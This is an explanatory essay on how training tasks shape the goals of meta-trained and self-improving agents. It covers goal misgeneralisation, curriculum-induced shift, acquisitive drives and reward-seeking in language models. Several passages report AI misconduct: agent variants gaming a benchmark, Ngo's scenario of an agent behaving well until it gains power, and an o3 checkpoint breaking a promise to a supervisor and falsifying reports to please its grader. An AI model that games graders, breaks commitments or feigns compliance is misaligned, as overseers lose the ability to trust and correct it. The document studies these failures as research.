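After 80 iterations, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes were mostly practical. The agents gained more precise editing tools, made several attempts at a problem, and used a language model to choose the best attempt.

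Selection acted on the agents' code, and the weights of the language models stayed frozen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-improving systems by whether they update the model or the "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. Zhang and colleagues also kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive outside the code that an agent could edit.

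With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the code of the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19% for the original code with the same model. Much of the improvement evidently came from the scaffold and could be transferred to another model. This selection could not change any dispositions the model had acquired in its own training, because those stayed in the weights, but new instructions and tools could still change how those dispositions affected behaviour.

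Some variants raised their score without doing the intended work. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment.

Unlike the maze robot, which had no access to the archive that determined its novelty, a parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and has the task of improving on them. A language model can understand this task from its earlier training. It may therefore work towards a higher benchmark score because the scaffold gives it that task, even if selection has not given it that goal.

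## What goal a meta-trained agent carries into a new task

The mice so far have carried their goals in their weights, so only more training or selection could change what they ran towards. If a mouse has a memory and trains on many tasks that reward different things, it can learn to find out within an episode what is rewarded. It can keep doing so after training ends and its weights are fixed. This kind of training is called meta-reinforcement learning, and the mouse is then a meta-trained agent. It may go for cheese in one maze and for a dish in the next, so "reach the cheese" no longer describes its goal. But its training tasks still determine which goals it considers, which one it tries first and what makes it switch to another.

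### How a network with fixed weights can learn

The standard method dates from 2016, when *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) trained a recurrent network on a long series of trials, each devoted to a single task.

1. The training program draws a task at random, such as a maze with its target in a certain place.
2. The agent attempts this task several times. At each step it receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward for that action, and a signal if an attempt has just ended.
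3. The network keeps its memory from one attempt to the next and loses it only when a new task begins.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole trial.

Because the whole trial counts, the agent can benefit from using its first attempt to explore. In a maze whose target stays put, the best strategy is to search efficiently once, remember where the target was, and run straight to it on later attempts. Over many trials, the weights slowly come to encode a much faster way of learning that uses only the agent's memory.

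In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested nearly the same design on slot machines with two arms, each paying out with its own unknown probability. They trained the agent for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, froze its weights and tested it on 300 new machines. It wasted fewer pulls than two well-known algorithms for this problem, though more than the Gittins index, the optimal method. When they removed reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance. So the forum argument about levers, that a simple algorithm can train a network that tracks reward, had experimental support years before it was posted.

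The learned procedure is good but imperfect. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the agent that Duan and colleagues trained collected an average total reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9 against 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so it could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found that strategy.

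It can also be hard to infer such an agent's goal from a single action. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, one of eleven arms paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid at most 1, but its exact payout showed which arm paid 5. The agent had five pulls. It pulled the informative arm first, which paid 0.55 on average, although any other arm would have paid 1.4 on average. It then pulled the best arm every time. An observer who saw only the first pull might conclude that the agent preferred the worst arm.

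### Telling the agent its goal or leaving it to find out

These agents have to infer from reward what they should pursue. The clearest case is a task that Wang and colleagues adapted from experiments with monkeys. In each episode the agent sees the same two pictures up to ten times, randomly swapped between left and right. One picture gives a reward of 1 and the other −1. When tested on pictures that had never appeared in training, a well-trained agent guessed the first time and chose the rewarded picture from then on, whether or not its guess was right. (With the better of two network designs and its best settings, 43% of training runs reached top performance.) The agent's goal can't have been any particular picture, but "choose whichever picture is rewarded" predicts its behaviour in every episode.

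The alternative is to state the goal in the agent's observation. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, did this in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generates the terrain, objects and game rules. A goal is a logical combination of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. The training run combined several objectives.

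| Part of the run | What XLand used |
|---|---|
| Filter on training tasks | The agent rarely scores high, it reliably beats a policy of random actions by some margin, and random actions score poorly |
| Selection criterion | An agent replaces another only if it is at least as good at every measured percentile of its scores over a set of validation tasks, and better at one |
| Task reward | 1 for every time step in which the agent's goal holds |
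| Goal description | The agent's own goal, in a formal notation |
| Other inputs to the agent | Its camera view and whether it is holding something, but neither its reward nor the other players' goals |

The percentiles run from the worst score to the median, with each score scaled by an estimate of the best achievable. An agent that excels in a third of the games and scores zero in the rest therefore ranks below one that does passably in most of them. The next agents inherit the winner's weights, current task distribution and filter thresholds, with small changes to the thresholds, so selection also affects which tasks they practise on.

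The task reward in the table applies to the last three of five generations. In the first two, the agent earned a reward whenever its goal changed from false to true or from true to false, so to keep earning rewards it had to repeatedly achieve and undo the goal. Stooke and colleagues wanted agents to get at least some reward in as many tasks as possible. Ordinary reward had discouraged this because moving an object might make a true goal false, and the agent couldn't see its reward to check whether the goal was already true. Each new generation started by imitating the best agent from the previous one.

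The agent observes its goal but never the filter or the percentiles. Because the goal varies from task to task, the agent has to use the goal's description. The network is designed to help with this: it builds up its memory of the world without access to the goal, then uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts. The trained agents could play games they had not seen in training, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

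The XLand agent also experiments, rearranging things until it recognises that its goal holds. It can recognise this only from what it sees, because reward is not among its inputs. If a new task rewarded something other than the described goal, the agent would therefore have no way of finding out. The picture-choosing agent would find out after one wrong choice. The XLand agent does not, however, need to make a wrong choice to learn the goal it is given.

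Like learnability, the filter can discard tasks that would correct a wrong goal, because an agent that misreads a type of goal and scores nothing on those tasks does no better than random actions. This follows from the filter's rules, but Stooke and colleagues don't report whether it happened.

Stating the goal doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue it, either. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, an instruction and ten worked examples. The task was to evaluate expressions such as $x+y-3$, asking the user for any unknown values first. All ten examples had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three, but when there were none it still tended to ask a question, such as "What's 6?". The instruction said to give the answer once all the values were known, and the examples fitted that rule, but they also fitted a rule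 of always asking something first.

### The training tasks as a prior

One general account describes what a network like this learns in Bayesian terms. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, credit this account to Ortega and colleagues (2019). Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, cite Mikulik and colleagues (2020) for a similar view, in which training stores in the weights a procedure for near-optimal Bayesian behaviour.

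The reasoning is short. Suppose training draws task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$, and write $\tau$ for everything the agent has observed and done so far in the current task. Among all the training tasks in which the agent reaches this point, task $\theta$ makes up a share

$$P(\theta\mid\tau)=\frac{P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(\tau\mid\theta')}$$

The policy with the highest average return in training takes the action that does best on average over these shares. It therefore behaves as if it had started with $P(\theta)$ as its prior and updated on the evidence by Bayes's rule, though the network needn't represent any probabilities. If $\theta$ determines what is rewarded, then $P(\theta)$, which the task generator sets, acts as a prior over goals.

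Alver and Precup tested one part of this account, that the agent's memory is in effect a belief about which task it is in. They compared an ordinary RL² agent with one whose memory they erased after every attempt, but which they told which task it was in from the second attempt on. One test was a slot machine with two arms, one that always paid and one that never did. The other was a corridor with the goal at one of its two ends. In both tests, the two agents learned at a similar rate and ended with about the same score. Both agents guessed or searched on the first attempt, then went straight for the correct arm or end.

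This shows that the memory helped the agent as much as knowing the task. Alver and Precup also say the result confirms their hypothesis about what happens inside the network, which I think is too strong. They did not examine the network's internal activity, and with only two possible tasks, "repeat what worked, otherwise switch" produces the same behaviour as a full Bayesian update. What happens when the prior is wrong supports the account better.

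Wang and colleagues trained agents on two-armed slot machines where the arms' chances of reward always added up to 1, so a poor left arm meant a good right arm. The agents did very well on these machines, but on machines with independent arms, where both can be poor, they did worse than an agent trained on independent arms. They had evidently learned to judge one arm by the other, which misled them when the arms were independent.

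Wang and colleagues also found that agents trained only on hard machines, where the chances were 0.4 and 0.6, generalised relatively poorly to easier ones. This matters for any generator that favours difficult tasks. Agents trained on easy or medium machines did as well on the hard ones as agents trained only on hard machines, or slightly better. Their tentative explanation is that hard training problems may be difficult to solve in the first place.

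### A mouse that tries the dish first

Suppose now that the mouse's maze contains both cheese and a dish, and only one of them pays. Nothing in the maze shows which. In the real world it is the cheese 90% of the time and the dish 10%. The mouse earns 1 if it picks correctly first time, and 0.9 if it has to go to the other object afterwards. If a share $q$ of tasks are dish tasks, the two possible orders earn on average

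$$V_{\text{cheese first}}=(1-q)+0.9\,q=1-0.1\,q$$

$$V_{\text{dish first}}=q+0.9\,(1-q)=0.9+0.1\,q$$

| Share of dish tasks | Cheese first | Dish first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the real mix) | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 70% | 0.93 | 0.97 |

If a generator makes 70% of the training tasks dish tasks, the mouse does best in training by trying the dish first. In the real mix of tasks, trying the dish first earns 0.91 out of an achievable 0.99. The task reward was correct in every task, and the mouse may have learned perfectly from the tasks it had.

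A loss of 0.08 is small, though, because the mouse can learn within the episode that the dish is worthless and go to the cheese instead. A mouse without a memory that always ran to the dish and stopped there would receive only 0.1 in the real mix. But the mouse can recover from a wrong goal only if it gets a second try, can tell that the first one failed, and trained on some tasks in which the cheese was rewarded. If the cheese was never rewarded in training, its prior probability is zero, and a mouse that finds the dish worthless has no learned reason to try the cheese.

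A generator that maximises regret would settle at an even split of cheese and dish tasks, not at 70%. When the mouse tries cheese first, its regret is 0 on cheese tasks and 0.1 on dish tasks, so the generator shifts to dish tasks. Once the mouse switches to trying the dish first, the generator shifts back. They reach a balance when the split is even and the mouse picks its first object by tossing a coin, which leaves a regret of 0.05 on either kind of task. In the real mix, that mouse earns 0.95, which is 0.04 less than it would earn with the best order. But no change in the mix can make it lose more than 0.05, so the coin toss is a defensible choice if nobody knows the real mix.

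#### When a shift in the training tasks does harm

In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. Their example is a self-driving car on roads with occasional ice that is hard to see in advance. A good curriculum includes a lot of ice, because the car needs practice on it. But the car may then learn to expect ice often and drive very slowly in fair weather.

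Write $V(\pi\mid\tau)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ after history $\tau$ under the curriculum's mix of tasks, and $\overline V$ for the same quantity under the real mix. The shift is harmful if, for some history,

$$\arg\max_\pi V(\pi\mid\tau)\neq\arg\max_\pi \overline V(\pi\mid\tau)$$

Jiang and colleagues show that this can happen only when the history leaves the task uncertain, provided that every real task has some chance of appearing in training. If the agent knows which task it is in, how common that task was in training doesn't change the best action. They use the term "aleatoric parameters" for the features that remain uncertain.

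This is a reason to tell the agent its goal. If a sign at the entrance said "cheese" or "dish", the best policy would be to follow the sign, however often each word had come up in training. The XLand agent is likewise told its own goal. It is still uncertain about the other players' goals, so a generator that pitted it mostly against opponents could make it too suspicious of allies. A real network could also mishandle a rare sign because it hadn't had enough practice with it.

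The simplest remedy is to draw the uncertain features from the real distribution and let the generator control everything else. Then 10% of the mouse's training tasks would be dish tasks, which is probably enough. But the car would meet ice as rarely in training as on the road, and might never learn to handle it.

Jiang and colleagues therefore propose SAMPLR, which builds on robust PLR. It keeps the biased selection of tasks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step of a replayed level, SAMPLR calculates the probability of each possible state of the world, given the agent's history and the *real* distribution. It samples a state from these probabilities, applies the agent's action to that state in the simulator, and trains the agent on the resulting reward and next state. The mouse's first run towards the cheese is therefore rewarded 90% of the time, even if the generator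 picked a level where going to the dish is rewarded. After the mouse has tried the cheese and found no reward, only the dish remains possible, and the mouse practises that situation far more often than it would under random training.

The SAMPLR paper proves that, with its correction, the policy at equilibrium is optimal for the real distribution after every history that occurs in training. It also reports that SAMPLR learned robust policies in two test domains where robust PLR failed because of the shift between the training and real distributions. Jiang repeats the analysis in his thesis and describes the damage to uncorrected policies as severe.

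SAMPLR needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and it needs the real distribution, or at least samples from which to estimate it. A designer can look up how often roads freeze, but it is much less clear where to find a distribution over goals. If a system is meant to handle tasks that nobody has thought of yet, the designer has to choose a prior without knowing how often users will want cheese.

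### An agent that follows a misleading partner

An agent may also fail to use evidence it plainly has. The best example is the agent that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained in a 3D landscape with at least four coloured spheres. The agent had to visit the spheres in a hidden cyclic order, with a reward of 1 for each correct sphere and −1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random order is right one time in twelve. During training, the agent usually had a scripted partner that knew the order but kept disappearing and reappearing. The agent got no reward for following the partner, but following was the easiest way to find the order. It learned to follow the partner and then to continue from memory when the partner was gone.

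Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired this agent with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a policy of random actions. The agent's inputs included its last reward, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw the same thing, and found that the agent kept repeating a wrong route even after the partner had left. The goal of repeating the partner's route predicts all this behaviour, unlike the goal of visiting the spheres in the rewarded order.

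This agent could see its reward and had a memory, but it learned to follow its partner rather than to pursue reward. The picture-choosing agent needed its reward to find out which picture was rewarded, whereas this agent could always get the answer from its partner's route. A penalty during training probably meant that the agent had strayed from the route and could correct this by following more closely. This is my reading of the set-up, and nobody has tested it directly.

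The same agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to goals. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Alver and Precup mention another apparent failure of capability, which Houthooft and colleagues reported in 2018. An RL² agent that had learned to walk a simulated ant robot forwards couldn't walk it in the opposite direction. Alver and Precup's explanation is that walking backwards was not among the training tasks, so the agent couldn't form the right belief about what to do. We would need to know what the ant did instead to be sure that this was a failure of capability, because if it walked forwards well rather than falling over, the agent would look more like one with the wrong goal.

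Bhoopchand and colleagues found that a linear classifier could detect from the memory of their agent's network whether the partner was present. They also found individual "social neurons" that carried this information, partly because they had trained the network to predict the partner's position as a side task. Another neuron became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not it was the right one. This fits the agent's behaviour, but it is weak evidence about the agent's goal, because other neurons may well have tracked the reward.

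#### What the task generator contributed

The score that steered the generator in this experiment measured how much the agent gained from its partner. Let $E$ be the partner's own score, and let $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{half}}$ and $A_{\text{solo}}$ be the agent's scores when the partner is there throughout, for the first half, or not at all. The measure is

$$CT=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

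An agent that ignores its partner scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores about 0.75, and one that also remembers the route scores about 1. In the final version, the generator widened the range of tasks (larger worlds, rougher ground, more obstacles, a faster partner) when the score rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when the score fell below 0.75.

Without this generator, in a small flat world, the agent first learned to move about, then to follow, then to remember, and finally to work out the order by experimenting on its own. In that last stage its score kept rising while $CT$ fell back towards 0. When the generator could enlarge the world, the agent never reached that stage, and $CT$ stayed above 0.7.

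The evidence doesn't settle whether the generator caused the blind following. The generator selected tasks in which following was useful, which may have prevented the agent from outgrowing it. But experimenting alone is harder in a large world whatever the reason for its size, and Bhoopchand and colleagues don't report pairing the independent agent with an anti-expert. They attribute the blind following to the agent having only ever met near-perfect partners. The generator could vary the partner's speed and how often it disappeared, but not whether it was right. In the terms of the cheese mazes, a level with a wrong partner is a distinguishing level, and the level space contained none.

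Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with other objectives. The Bayesian account gives a rough idea of how few might be needed. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of partners are wrong, that following a wrong partner always brings a penalty, and that an agent following a good partner blunders into a penalty with probability $a$ at each sphere. After $k$ penalties in a row, the odds that the partner is wrong are

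$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left(\frac1a\right)^{k}$$

If $\varepsilon=0$, the probability that the partner is wrong stays at zero no matter how many penalties the learner receives. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $a=0.05$, that probability is 17% after one penalty and 80% after two, so an ideal learner would soon stop following the partner.

A trained network might not learn to doubt its partner. If only 1% of partners are wrong, always trusting them reduces average reward only slightly, as with the rarely moved cheese under domain randomisation. A generator that searched for high regret would produce more wrong partners. But if half the partners in training were wrong, the agent would also learn to distrust good partners from the start, just as the car learned to expect ice. Correcting that would require something like SAMPLR and an estimate of how often real partners are wrong.

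## What the variety and order of tasks leave behind in an agent

The agent that kept following its partner despite repeated penalties had trained only on tasks where following earned reward. Most habits raise reward in some tasks and lower it in others, so training on many kinds of task should weaken them. Habits that help in almost every task should grow stronger. The usual candidates are gathering resources, keeping options open and, for a language model whose answers are graded by a program, giving answers that the program scores highly. The order of the tasks also matters if early habits persist after the tasks that produced them end.

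### Why variety might favour acquisitive agents

Let $b_\theta(d)$ be the extra return an agent gets in level $\theta$ by acting on a drive $d$. Over the training distribution $\Lambda$, the drive gains

$$\bar b(d)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[b_\theta(d)\big]$$

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of task. An urge to go to cheese raises an agent's score by 1 in one kind and lowers it by 0.2 in each of the other nine, so its average gain is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08. An urge to pick up tools raises the score by only 0.2, but does so in all ten. Training should weaken the first urge and strengthen the second.

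If half the tasks reward agents for building towers and half reward them for taking towers down, a preference for tall towers earns no net reward. But levers, pulleys and willing helpers are useful for both tasks, so training still rewards a preference for having them.

Ngo (2020), in *Multi-agent safety*, applies this reasoning to agents that train together in a large simulated world. He imagines them competing for virtual food and, to get more of it, working out the physics of their world, inventing ways to communicate or forming coalitions. The agents are rewarded only for food, and most of the pressure to become capable comes from other agents. Ngo expects gathering resources and building coalitions to be useful in almost any situation in such training, so they could become core motivations. Competition makes this more likely, because a rival can take any resources an agent leaves unclaimed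 and use them against it.

Ngo's argument concerns how training gives an agent a goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known argument starts from an agent that already has one, and holds that almost any goal gives the agent reason to acquire resources.

Variety needn't remove a narrow goal, though. If the agent can tell which kind of task it faces, it can go for cheese only when cheese is rewarded, and the urge then raises average reward by 0.1 instead of lowering it by 0.08. Variety can thus make a goal conditional on evidence, as with the agents that learned within an episode to choose whichever picture was rewarded, but a drive that is rewarded in every task gains nothing from such a condition.

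### When a useful behaviour becomes a goal

A behaviour can help in every task without becoming something the agent pursues for its own sake. One mouse may pick up keys only when there is a chest to open, while another collects them whether or not there are chests. If keys are useful in every training task, both mice score the same. Always collecting keys may also be easier to learn. The argument about common drives therefore depends on there being few training tasks where the drive is useless or harmful.

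The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an experiment where this seems to have happened. In a small grid world, an agent scored points by collecting apples while five monsters chased it. Touching a monster killed the agent unless it held a shield, in which case the monster was destroyed and the shield was used up. Training runs were short, so monsters were usually present and shields mattered roughly as much as apples. In longer test runs, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had run out, when it could no longer use them.

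The post lists several goals that fit the training runs, including "collect shields and apples" and "collect shields while there are monsters, and apples". The agent behaved as if it had the first, simpler goal. This is good evidence that a protective habit can persist after it stops being useful, but the habit wasn't very general, since it concerned one kind of object. The result doesn't show that an agent trained in thousands of different worlds would acquire an abstract drive to gather resources.

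A capable planner may have less need for an ingrained drive to accumulate resources, because it can work out in each task whether they will help. That would make it safer in tasks where resources are no use, but hardly any safer where they are useful, because Bostrom's argument then applies and the planner gathers them anyway. The difference matters most when the goal is modest. A planner whose goal is to sort one drawer has little reason to accumulate anything, but an agent with the ingrained drive might still do so.

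### Making the drive costly

A generator could produce tasks in which hoarding loses reward. Keys and Chests was a small version of this, and there ACCEL with exact regret stopped the mouse from collecting useless keys. So the argument about common drives shows that variety alone is a poor safeguard against hoarding, not that open-ended training must produce it. If resources help in every task, adding more kinds of task won't correct the hoarding.

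The tasks have to target the drive itself. A designer who suspects that an agent favors towers can reward it for demolishing them. If the agent favors tools, the designer needs tasks where picking up tools wastes time or harms the result. Such tasks are harder to design when the drive emerged from competition and nobody wrote it into the reward. They may also be harder to arrange in a competitive world than in a maze, since removing the advantage of resources could remove much of what made the competition useful for training.

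Ngo doubts that fine-tuning, a little extra training at the end, would fix the problem. He imagines an agent that has acquired a drive to amass resources and is then fine-tuned to run a company without hoarding for itself. The agent could lose the drive, or it could conclude that the best way to amass resources in the long run is to behave well until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second is more likely because it takes only one further inference, whereas losing the drive means removing a goal that training has reinforced for a very long time.

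That seems right about the reward, since a drive that never shows during fine-tuning never lowers it. But the number of inferences each outcome requires doesn't determine which one training produces, and the second requires an agent that can foresee the end of its own training. If a simple agent hoarded openly, fine-tuning would penalise the hoarding directly.

Ngo also proposes training agents to be obedient. When a commenter objected that agents might learn to obey only to get resources, he replied that timing could make a large difference. Obedience training might start 20% of the way through training, whereas fine-tuning for a job might start at 99%.

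### A drive that no training task can make costly

Aiming for a high score from the grader is a special case. The grader is whatever scores a model's outputs, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code, and in this kind of training the score is the task reward. A model that aims for a high score therefore has no regret on any task it can solve. If the grader scores a task wrongly, that model gets more reward than one that does what the designer wanted. Such a task would distinguish the two goals, but training on it would reinforce aiming for the score.

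Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that tracking the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well across many environments, so continued reinforcement learning should make models more likely to find it. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. This definition excludes models that earn high reward by habit or cheat in a single fixed way, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped.

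A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so the experimenters changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and the company's leadership wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models respond, so that the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

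The two parties must want conflicting things. In early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please the user.

Let $p_1$ be how often the model's code has feature $f$ when the model believes that the grader prefers $f$ and another party prefers the opposite. Let $p_2$ be how often the code has $f$ when the model believes the reverse. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

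$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it still worked for two versions, but it showed the user-pleasing version slightly favouring the grader. They attribute this partly to the original model, which already leaned towards the grader.

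#### What happened during o3's training

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. The features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly favored the grader as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

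A second test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | $\Delta_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
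| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had trained on any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty caused the larger change. It made the model keep its word even though the model also believed that leadership preferred a finished task. So the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. The pattern was similar in a task about falsifying reports.

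"Do what the grader rewards" predicts the late checkpoint's choices in these tests better than "do what the developer wants", so it looks like an acquired goal in the behavioural sense, at least for coding. The test doesn't show whether the model values approval for itself or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both.

Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to cheat in from harder ones, and that this distinction grows over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was apparently helping it earn reward.

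None of this isolates variety as the cause. The o3 comparison is between earlier and later points in one run, so it shows that more training went with more grader-seeking, but it doesn't compare a broad mix of tasks with a narrow one. What a model practises may also matter more than how many kinds of task it sees. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests moved towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by 86 percentage points on average, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2 percentage points. To test the effect of variety, someone would have to train the same model for equally long on few and on many kinds of graded task, then measure grader-seeking in each case.

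### Maze agents with different histories

Rerunning a large language model's training in a different order would be very expensive, but it is easy with small agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. An agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Each goal was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring.

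The experimenters trained twelve agents on one goal each for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the red or black goals. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. In the tests, they placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, across 100 attempts. Adding one new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs.

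Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences between objects it had never seen together. To find out whether it did, Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, so that the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{score}(A)-\mathrm{score}(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its favourite in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This average comes from a larger set of about 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It measures how consistent the agents were, not how well their preferences could be predicted from their training.

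Some features carried over more easily than others. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things, while one trained on a red diamond went for red things and only weakly for diamonds. Black, the colour of the walls, carried over least.

Agents trained in two stages kept much of what they learned in the first. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though it had received no reward for either in the last 3 million steps. Agents trained on more features also pursued more kinds of object, so the added variety did not cancel their preferences.

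When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and partly blocked it from learning to value the new one. An agent that learned to reach a red object of another shape before training on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Presumably the first agent was already heading for the cross because it was red, so it had little left to learn. Consistent with this, some agents' rewards didn't drop at all when the goal changed. Reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably when they shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they had nothing in common.

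### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's model of these effects, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list $u$ of ten numbers. An object is a list $x$ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

$$v(x)=x\cdot Su$$

where $S$ is a table that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one affects another. In a maze with a single object, the modelled agent reaches it with probability $p=\sigma(v)$. Each stage of training is simulated by adjusting $u$ in small steps to increase

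$$J=p+\tau\,h(p)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome, which is largest at $p=0.5$. The second term stops the value from growing for ever, and $J$ is highest when $v=1/\tau$. Starting from $u_0$, a full stage of training on goal $x$ therefore leads to

$$u=u_0+\frac{1/\tau-x\cdot Su_0}{\lVert S^{\top}x\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}x$$

The numerator is how far the goal's value still has to rise. If the agent already values the goal highly because of an old feature, the new feature gets little.

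Suppose that no feature affects another, all are learned equally fast, every value starts at 0 and the target $1/\tau$ is 1. The formula then gives these values, which are illustrative, not measured.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
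| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because red-cross mazes never involve them. In the third, red already supplies half of the value needed, so the cross gains half as much as it otherwise would.

Brown and Young fitted the real model's 57 parameters to 298 agents at once. They compared the model with versions that ignore the order of the stages or use only the last one. The error in the table is the distance between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better. The last two columns show how often each version predicted the favourite correctly, first with the outcome "neither object" included and then without it.

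| Version | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents | Right favourite | Right favourite, "neither" left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | n/a | n/a |

Predicting a two-stage agent's preferences without having seen any two-stage agents is impressive. The best possible error for scores fitted separately to every agent was 0.092, so the predictions could still improve. The 79.0% is probably fairer to compare with the 89.73%, since the consistency test also compared only the two objects.

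The table gives strong evidence that earlier training matters and much weaker evidence that its order does. Knowing which goals an agent had trained on, but not their order, was nearly as good as knowing the sequence. Brown and Young acknowledge this and suggest their model may not fully capture the effects of order. Each agent also had only one random seed, and all used the same kind of network and training algorithm.

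### From two stages to a generated curriculum

Brown and Young set the stages by hand, with one goal per stage and at most two stages, so applying their work to a program-generated curriculum is an extrapolation, though their formula allows a rough one. Suppose a curriculum always rewards reaching something red but changes the shape at every stage. In the simplified setting above, the value of red rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while each new shape gets 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. This agrees with the argument about common drives, since the shared feature comes to account for nearly all of the value in each new stage. But the first shape keeps its 0.5 indefinitely, because nothing in the later stages lowers it.

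The result changes if a generator keeps returning to the same four shapes, as PLR does with its stored levels. Repeated use of the formula then brings the values to 0.8 for red and 0.2 for each shape, whichever shape came first. Order should therefore matter most for tasks that the generator drops early and never revisits. A generator that scores levels by regret or learnability will drop many tasks this way, because both scores fall to zero once the agent has mastered a task.

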